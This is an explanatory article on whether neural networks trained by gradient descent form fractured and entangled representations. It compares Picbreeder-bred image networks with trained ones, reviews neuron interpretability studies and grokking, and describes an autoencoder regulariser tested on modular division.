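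Picbreeder showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and let them choose one or more as parents. To produce the next 15, it made small random changes to the weights of the networks that drew the parents, and occasionally added a neuron or a connection. The process had no target and used no training images. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th rounds, long before anything looked like a skull.

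Kumar and colleagues tried three times to train the bred network's irregular wiring with gradient descent, and failed each time. They therefore rewrote the network as a standard layered one that performs exactly the same calculation, replaced its weights with random values, and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's 65,536 pixels. The trained network's skull looks the same as the original. The bred weights are one possible setting of the layered network's weights, so it could have represented the bred solution, but gradient descent found a different one.

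### Neurons as pictures

These networks take a pixel's position as input, so the researchers can test every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model. They record a neuron's activation at each position and colour that pixel red for a low value or blue for a high one. The resulting image shows the neuron's entire behaviour.

In the bred network, these images become symmetric in an early layer and mostly stay that way. Different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the images show irregular patches and fine ripples. Their left and right halves do not match until the output, after 12 layers. The network seems to compute the two sides of the skull separately, which makes the skull's symmetry a fractured concept.

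A weight sweep tests this more directly. The researchers change one weight in small steps, leave the others alone, and redraw the picture each time. One weight in the bred network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes it wink. Kenneth Stanley, one of the researchers, says in *Ken Stanley on the AI Representation Problem*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, that one sweep in the trained network takes a dent out of a cheek and another makes an eye disappear.

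Networks that draw an apple gave similar results. One weight in the bred network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained version, one weight changes both the apple's size and its stem, an example of entanglement. Kumar and colleagues published every sweep, so readers can check whether the printed examples are typical.

A much simpler invented example shows why a sweep can reveal fracture. Suppose a network must output a pixel's distance from the vertical midline, which is 3 at both x = 3 and x = −3. Network A has one neuron that computes |x| and multiplies it by a weight of 1. Network B has two neurons, one for each side:

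output = w₁ max(x, 0) + w₂ max(−x, 0)

With w₁ = w₂ = 1, both networks give the same output everywhere. Doubling the weight in network A raises the output to 6 on both sides, but doubling w₁ in network B raises it to 6 on the right and leaves it at 3 on the left.

The comparison favours the bred network in one way. Picbreeder made new pictures by changing weights at random, and people kept the ones they liked. A network whose pictures stay attractive after a small weight change is likely to have more descendants, so breeding indirectly selected for good weight sweeps, while gradient descent did not. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that breeding is a better training method, and they suspect that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent itself. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the same kind of evolutionary software, when set to reproduce a particular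 Picbreeder image, built much larger networks than the originals.

### Could a rotation reveal hidden order?

A network's activations may have order that isn't visible in individual neurons. Suppose two neurons compute x² + x and x² − x. Neither function is symmetric about x = 0, but their sum, 2x², is, and their difference is 2x. Rotating the activation space replaces neurons with weighted sums of this kind, so it could reveal that order.

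Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first used principal component analysis to redraw each layer along its directions of greatest variance. The trained skull network looked slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the bred one. They then repeated the sweeps in random directions, changing many weights at once, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained skull still lost its shape.

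These tests make hidden order less likely but do not rule it out. A random direction would nearly always mix x² with x again, so trying random directions is a poor way to find the one rotation that separates them. A better test would be to search each layer for the weighted sums whose left and right halves differ least.

Even without that search, we know that rotation can't explain all of the asymmetry. Any weighted sum of symmetric patterns is symmetric, so if all of a layer's patterns were symmetric after a rotation, its neurons would already have been symmetric before it. At most, a rotation could reveal some symmetric patterns among lopsided ones. The objection is stronger against the claim of entanglement, because a rotation could separate an eye from a mouth even if every neuron responds to both.

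### Why close activations do not settle the matter

Networks A and B also show why measuring nearness can fail to reveal a split in the weights. In network B, the activations of the two neurons are (3, 0) at x = 3 and (0, 3) at x = −3, so the cosine between these vectors is 0. One layer later, the value is 3 for both inputs. A researcher who recorded only the later layer would find a perfect match and might conclude that the network computes distance in only one way.

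The same can happen in a transformer if one group of neurons counts bricks, another counts apples, and both add the same vector for "nine" to the activation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* makes the related theoretical point that, in a family of causal models, later parts of a network often compensate for a fracture within a concept.

Switching neurons off would distinguish the two cases. Without its first neuron, network B fails on the right but still works on the left. In a language model, a researcher could find the neurons that matter most for counting bricks, switch them off, and check whether the model can still count apples. If it can, the two abilities have at least partly separate mechanisms. If it can't, the shared neurons may do something other than counting, such as processing the question, so the researcher should also test an unrelated task.

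### Evidence from language models

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent answers as evidence. Their best-known example is the failure of GPT-3, released in 2020, to add up chickens, ducks and geese. Their newer examples, from GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, are also out of date. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list in all three trials, but failed all three trials with the words of the sentence "I am coming for tomorrow that way." Its image generator could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

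A model could fail in both examples without having two separate procedures. In the word task, GPT-4o changed "I" to "You" or "We" and also changed "am" to "were" or "are", despite being told to leave "am" alone. A single replacement procedure combined with a strong habit of writing grammatical sentences would make that mistake. Kumar and colleagues recognise this habit and count it as a sign of entanglement. A list of unrelated words such as "lamp, river, seven" would have been a better test of fracture, because it has no grammar to preserve. The model might have failed on the ape pictures because it had seen few ape hands, even if it used the same procedure for both species.

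Studies of what happens inside networks provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. The transformer tracks the board with many narrow rules, including one that applies only when squares B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. A person would use one rule for capturing pieces anywhere on the board, so the transformer's many rules are close to fracture as Kumar and colleagues define it.

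They also cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, some of which work only for numbers in a certain range. This is fracture if different rules do the same job for different numbers. When Claude added 36 and 59, one of its steps was a rough estimate from "around 40" and "around 50". Several steps that contribute to one answer are a division of labour, and would be fracture only if the model used a different set of steps in another context.

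Sheppard and colleagues also cite a more recent finding by Dong and colleagues (2026) that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after rewording that preserved the meaning. This shows that the model is inconsistent, but not where in the network the inconsistency arises. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence in the smooth curves and rings that language models form for counting, days and colours. They suggest that models represent well-covered topics in a unified way and fracture those with little training data. That is plausible, but a ring in the activations is no better evidence of how many mechanisms produce it than the shared value of 3 is in network B.

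Stanley concedes in the interview that the problem might disappear as networks grow, since the picture networks have dozens to hundreds of connections and large language models have billions. Stanley regards the evidence from language models as indirect and short of proof, and also concedes that there is no good general measure of fracture and entanglement. How far a network can be compressed gives some indication of fracture, because a network that reuses its parts needs less information. But compression does not show whether the parts are divided up sensibly, and a well-organised network might even be less compressed. Sheppard and colleagues were still calling for better measures in November 2026.

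### Clean neurons

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), part of a debate that began in October 2026, argues that researchers can understand most individual neurons. This seems at first to contradict all of the above. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some apparent mixtures developed in steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

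*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, finds that neurons are sparse, predictable, and easy to describe briefly. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. This would help a search for fractured concepts, because researchers who work with neurons directly do not have to worry that the autoencoder, rather than the network, has split a concept.

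In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to the running vector instead of what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it makes the same contribution in both cases, which is to promote the word "John".

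These findings mainly concern entanglement, because neurons with a single function are evidence against interference between unrelated functions. They are weaker evidence about the connections between neurons, where Kumar and colleagues look for entanglement. They also cast doubt on the 2025 paper's suggestion that neurons with several unrelated functions probably result from fractured and entangled circuitry. Sheppard and colleagues no longer rely on this link, and say they do not mean that such neurons are a sign of a bad representation.

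Fracture is the reverse problem, in which one job is spread over several mechanisms. A network can be fractured even if every neuron in it is clean. Both neurons in network B are easy to describe, since one measures distance on the right and the other measures distance on the left. A language model could likewise have one clean neuron for counting bricks and another for counting apples, and both would score perfectly in a survey of single neurons.

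Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. Where a small network had one neuron for cars, a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This split could be useful or needless, depending on whether the larger network has to learn facts about all cars separately for each kind. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, because the model recalls the fact through several readable paths. The fact is fractured if different questions about it use different paths, but only distributed if all the paths work together on every question.

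Critics doubt that the matter is as clear as Cammarata suggests. According to a Newsroom America report on the essay (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions the claim about sparsity. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of one model that were in use, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. For the same rise in error, the largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller *share* of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total. The extra neurons could be duplicates or represent finer detail, so this result doesn't show whether larger models are more fractured.

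### Grokking as possible unification

A network might repair a fracture by itself if it trains for long enough. In 2022, Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to solve new problems long after it has learned its training problems perfectly. In a typical run by Sheppard and colleagues, a small transformer solved 99% of its training problems within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% after about 79,000.

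The change inside the network is more gradual. Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a transformer learning modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and found regular patterns forming well before the jump in accuracy. They suggest that the network then loses the circuits it had used to memorise answers. Weight decay can cause this because it shrinks every weight a little at each step, so only weights that improve the predictions stay large.

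Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility that grokking turns fractured concepts into unified ones, and suggest that this may have happened to counting in GPT-4. One weakness of the comparison is that a network that hasn't yet grokked has memorised answers and fails on new problems, whereas the pieces of a fractured concept each work in their own context. Weight decay can remove memorised answers once a general procedure makes them unnecessary. But the brick-counter and the apple-counter both remain necessary until one can do the other's job, and weight decay doesn't train either to do that. Accuracy wouldn't reveal a merger, since the fractured skull network already draws every pixel correctly.

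Grokking is also slow, and Power and colleagues found that the number of steps it takes rises exponentially as the training data shrinks. This makes it least likely to repair fractures in topics with little data, which may be where fractures are most common. Stanley adds that learning a tidy representation from the start would take less work than learning a messy one and tidying it later.

### Rewarding regular patterns

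Sheppard and colleagues try to produce tidy representations during training. They add a second network, an autoencoder, which squeezes the main network's activation patterns through a narrow bottleneck and tries to rebuild them. They call it a unified factored organizer, or UFO. The main network learns its task while also trying to make its patterns easy to rebuild:

total loss = task loss + λ × (1/Kn) Σ |r̂ₖ − rₖ|²

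Here rₖ is one of K activation patterns, each a list of n numbers. r̂ₖ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of rₖ, and λ sets the strength of the pressure. A pattern can be one neuron's activations on every input (in a picture network, the neuron's image) or a whole layer's activations on one input.

The network could make the squared error a hundred times smaller just by making all its activations ten times smaller. To prevent this, the method first rescales each neuron's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It also starts with λ at zero, so the network can begin to learn its task before the pressure sets in.

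The autoencoder trains alongside the main network, but only on the parts it already rebuilds best, in some experiments just the top 10%. If it trained on every part, it would learn to rebuild the irregular patterns too, and training would not push the main network to change them.

They tested the method on Picbreeder's butterfly. An ordinary trained network produced the familiar disorder. With the autoencoder, more of the neurons' images were symmetric, and some showed prominent parts of the butterfly. This matters because the 2025 paper had raised the possibility that only an open-ended search like Picbreeder's could produce such representations. The improvement was not reliable, since it depended on the random starting weights, and both networks they show drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary one.

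Regular patterns are also not necessarily unified. When the autoencoder compressed one neuron at a time, it had to reduce each image to two numbers, and the network produced many near-copies of the same few images, which are easy to compress. The two neurons of network B are also easy to compress because their patterns are mirror images. An autoencoder could rebuild either one from a single number that indicates the side, so it would do little to penalize the fracture. Weight sweeps of the new butterfly networks would show whether the two wings now change together.

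### Division modulo 97

For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers start again at 0 after 96, and x/y is the number z for which z × y and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 problems. The researchers trained the transformer on half of them and counted the training steps until it solved at least 99% of the other half.

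They applied the autoencoder either to neurons or to attention weights, which determine how much information one token takes from another. All the runs in this table also used weight decay:

| Pattern that the autoencoder compresses | Median steps | Successful runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay alone) | 98,000 | 8 of 8 | 1.0 |
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 | 7 of 8 | 2.0 |
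| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 8 of 8 | 3.2 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 8 of 8 | 7.5 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 8 of 8 | 12.3 |

The twelvefold speed-up comes from the best of four versions, whose settings the researchers chose by trial and error. It is also measured in steps rather than computing time, and each step takes more computation with a second network to train. Even so, all four versions beat weight decay alone. Without weight decay, adding the autoencoder cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs with it never succeeded. When the autoencoder compressed single neurons instead, seven of the eight runs failed, so the pressure can also prevent learning.

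In a control test on a layer's attention weights, an untrained autoencoder with random weights still cut the median to 33,000 steps, so some of the benefit comes from forcing the patterns through any narrow bottleneck. The median was 41,000 steps when the autoencoder trained on all the patterns and 13,000 when it trained only on those it already rebuilt well, which supports the selective approach.

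Regularising attention weights produced the largest gains. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that attention may be especially important for the general solution, or that its smaller patterns are easier to regularise. Either way, the most effective version did not work by making activations for related problems more similar.

### From a small transformer to a trained language model

The speed-up shows that pressure towards regular patterns can help a network find a general procedure sooner, but not that the same pressure can join two procedures that already work. The autoencoder began to influence the transformer after 250 steps, when the transformer had barely started to learn and had no established structure to repair. A simple variation would be to let the transformer memorise its training problems first and introduce the autoencoder after 50,000 steps.

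The task also has only one context, so there was no second division procedure to merge with the first. A better test could borrow from the experiment with two copies of English. Researchers could write the division problems in two sets of symbols with no tokens in common, train a network until it solves both, and check whether it uses a separate mechanism for each. They could then add the autoencoder and teach the network something new in one set, such as another operation. If what it learned carried over to the other set only after the autoencoder had been applied, that would be direct evidence of repair.

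Language models raise further difficulties. The fastest version, which compresses one attention weight at a time, needs a fixed place in its pattern for every possible input. That is feasible for 9,312 problems but not for text. The versions that compress a layer on one input avoid this, but they still rely on every position in the sequence having a fixed role, as the dividend and divisor do here. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the method will need changes to work on larger networks and more varied data.

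Strong pressure to simplify could also erase detail that a trained language model needs. A bottleneck of two numbers may suit division, but language depends on many more fine distinctions. The butterfly's poorly drawn body is a small example of detail lost in this way. Applying the pressure only to suspected pieces of one concept would limit the damage, but someone would have to find those pieces first.

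Kumar and colleagues also mention the approach of removing surplus neurons from a trained network and then retraining it to recover what it lost. If a model lost its apple-counter but kept its brick-counter, it might learn to use the brick-counter for both, or it might just develop a new apple-counter. They offer this as speculation and did not test it.
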